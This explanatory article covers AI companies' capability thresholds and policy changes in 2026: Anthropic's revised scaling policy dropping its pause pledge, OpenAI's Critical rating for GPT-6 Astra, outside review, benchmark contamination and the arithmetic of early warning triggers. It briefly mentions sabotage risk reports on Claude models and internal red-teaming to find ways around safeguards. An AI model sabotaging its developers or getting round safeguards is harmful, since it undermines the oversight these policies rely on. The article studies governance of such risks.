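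### Capability thresholds at AI companies

AI companies already plan around specific capabilities instead of waiting for AGI. They promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold, which is a dangerous ability such as helping people make biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) calls these promises "if-then" commitments. It introduced them in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

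In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cyberattack ability under its framework, as a precaution. In August it announced that it couldn't rule out the top level, "Critical", for GPT-6 Astra, and it paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September, Astra became OpenAI's first model at the Critical level, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. OpenAI limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Two days later the company's president called Astra's release the beginning of the AGI era, but the restrictions made sense whether or not he was right.

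### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Besides committing to stronger safeguards, Anthropic promised in its original policy to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company dropped this promise in a new version of the policy on 24 February 2026.

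One reason was that the thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than Anthropic expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Because Anthropic was uncertain about the risk, it had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

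Anthropic had also hoped that governments would take over the harder parts, but they moved slowly. Some of the safeguards it had planned for later models may be impossible for one company to implement alone. It cites a RAND report that calls the highest standard of protection against theft by the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

The main argument in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) is that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive made the same point to TIME, questioning unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

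Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, which will seldom happen if, as Amodei says, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good protections, and its own are worse. By July, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) had added that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too.

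thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments and now relies on arguments that seem reasonable to itself. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post that gives the personal views of someone involved, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar promises. If so, the old pledge was weaker than many people had thought, and other companies' voluntary thresholds may be equally easy to change.

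Anthropic still paused after dropping the pledge. In November it held back new frontier models from general release because its filters against misuse weren't good enough, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). It also limited its own employees' use of one model. But the company is free to end such a pause, so a government can't build a plan on it.

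Anthropic now publishes safety goals and reports on its progress, instead of making hard commitments. One goal was to develop, by January 2027, an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards that worked as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists this goal as completed on 6 October 2026, though Anthropic assessed the result itself. Such work is useful whenever AGI arrives.

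### An outside judge

Anthropic's policy leaves the final decision about whether its risk assessments are adequate to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. It requires outside review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body at the company, approves the choice of reviewers and since April has been able to request a review in other cases. The reviewers can criticise the report but have no veto.

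Anthropic changed its definition of "highly capable" during the year. In February it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that this could refer to either faster progress or more productive researchers, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant faster progress. By July, the threshold would be met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if progress doubled for reasons that plausibly included automated research.

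METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had become 1.9 times as fast is very close to this second condition. The estimate's confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the threshold. Deciding whether Anthropic has met the condition will require judgement, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer.

Amodei has suggested that a new law could let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause is warranted. Evaluators from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are working inside Anthropic. They may spot a crossed threshold sooner than an outside agency would, but only a body with legal authority could make the company act on it.

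A company can also avoid some arguments by acting before it reaches the disputed threshold. In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it published one for Opus 4.6 anyway.

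### A fixed measure

A trigger is of little use if its measure changes meaning as AI improves. Public benchmarks have this problem. Sarma and colleagues note that models often reach the ceiling of leading benchmarks within two years, and that developers may train models on the questions. In one study, GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options on the MMLU test 57% of the time, which suggests it might have seen the test before. Sarma and colleagues recommend private test sets and tests with new questions every month. The questions can change as long as their difficulty and the scoring stay the same.

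According to thezvi, OpenAI has proposed that companies measure the pace of progress by a model's perplexity after pretraining, meaning how badly it predicts text. If every company used the same private text, they could compare models over many years, and scores would reach a ceiling more slowly than on an exam. But perplexity after pretraining misses what developers add later. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, depended heavily on the harness, even though its pretraining was the same.

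### Enough lead time

The trigger also has to come early enough for people to respond. Sarma and colleagues warn that yearly assessments will be too slow if AI transforms society in the late 2020s. The formula for extending a time horizon shows how early a trigger must be:

trigger level = dangerous level ÷ 2^(response time ÷ doubling time)

Suppose a government thinks AI will become dangerous when its time horizon reaches 2,000 hours, or one work-year, and the government needs 18 months to pass and enforce a law.

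| Doubling time | Warning from a trigger at 80 hours | Trigger level that gives 18 months' warning |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 14 months | 28 hours |
| 196 days | 2.5 years | 288 hours |

A trigger at 80 hours, or two working weeks, would leave plenty of time at the slow rate, but at the fast rate the law would come four months late. A government with a trigger therefore still has to forecast the speed of progress, even though it doesn't have to forecast the date of AGI. If it is unsure of the speed, it should choose the 28-hour trigger and accept that it may act much too early.

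A government can lose less by acting too early if it divides its response into stages, drafting the law at 28 hours and imposing expensive restrictions only at a higher level. OpenAI's High and Critical levels are stages of this kind. Its models went from High to Critical in less than seven months, so a government that had started an 18-month response at High would have finished almost a year after the models reached Critical.
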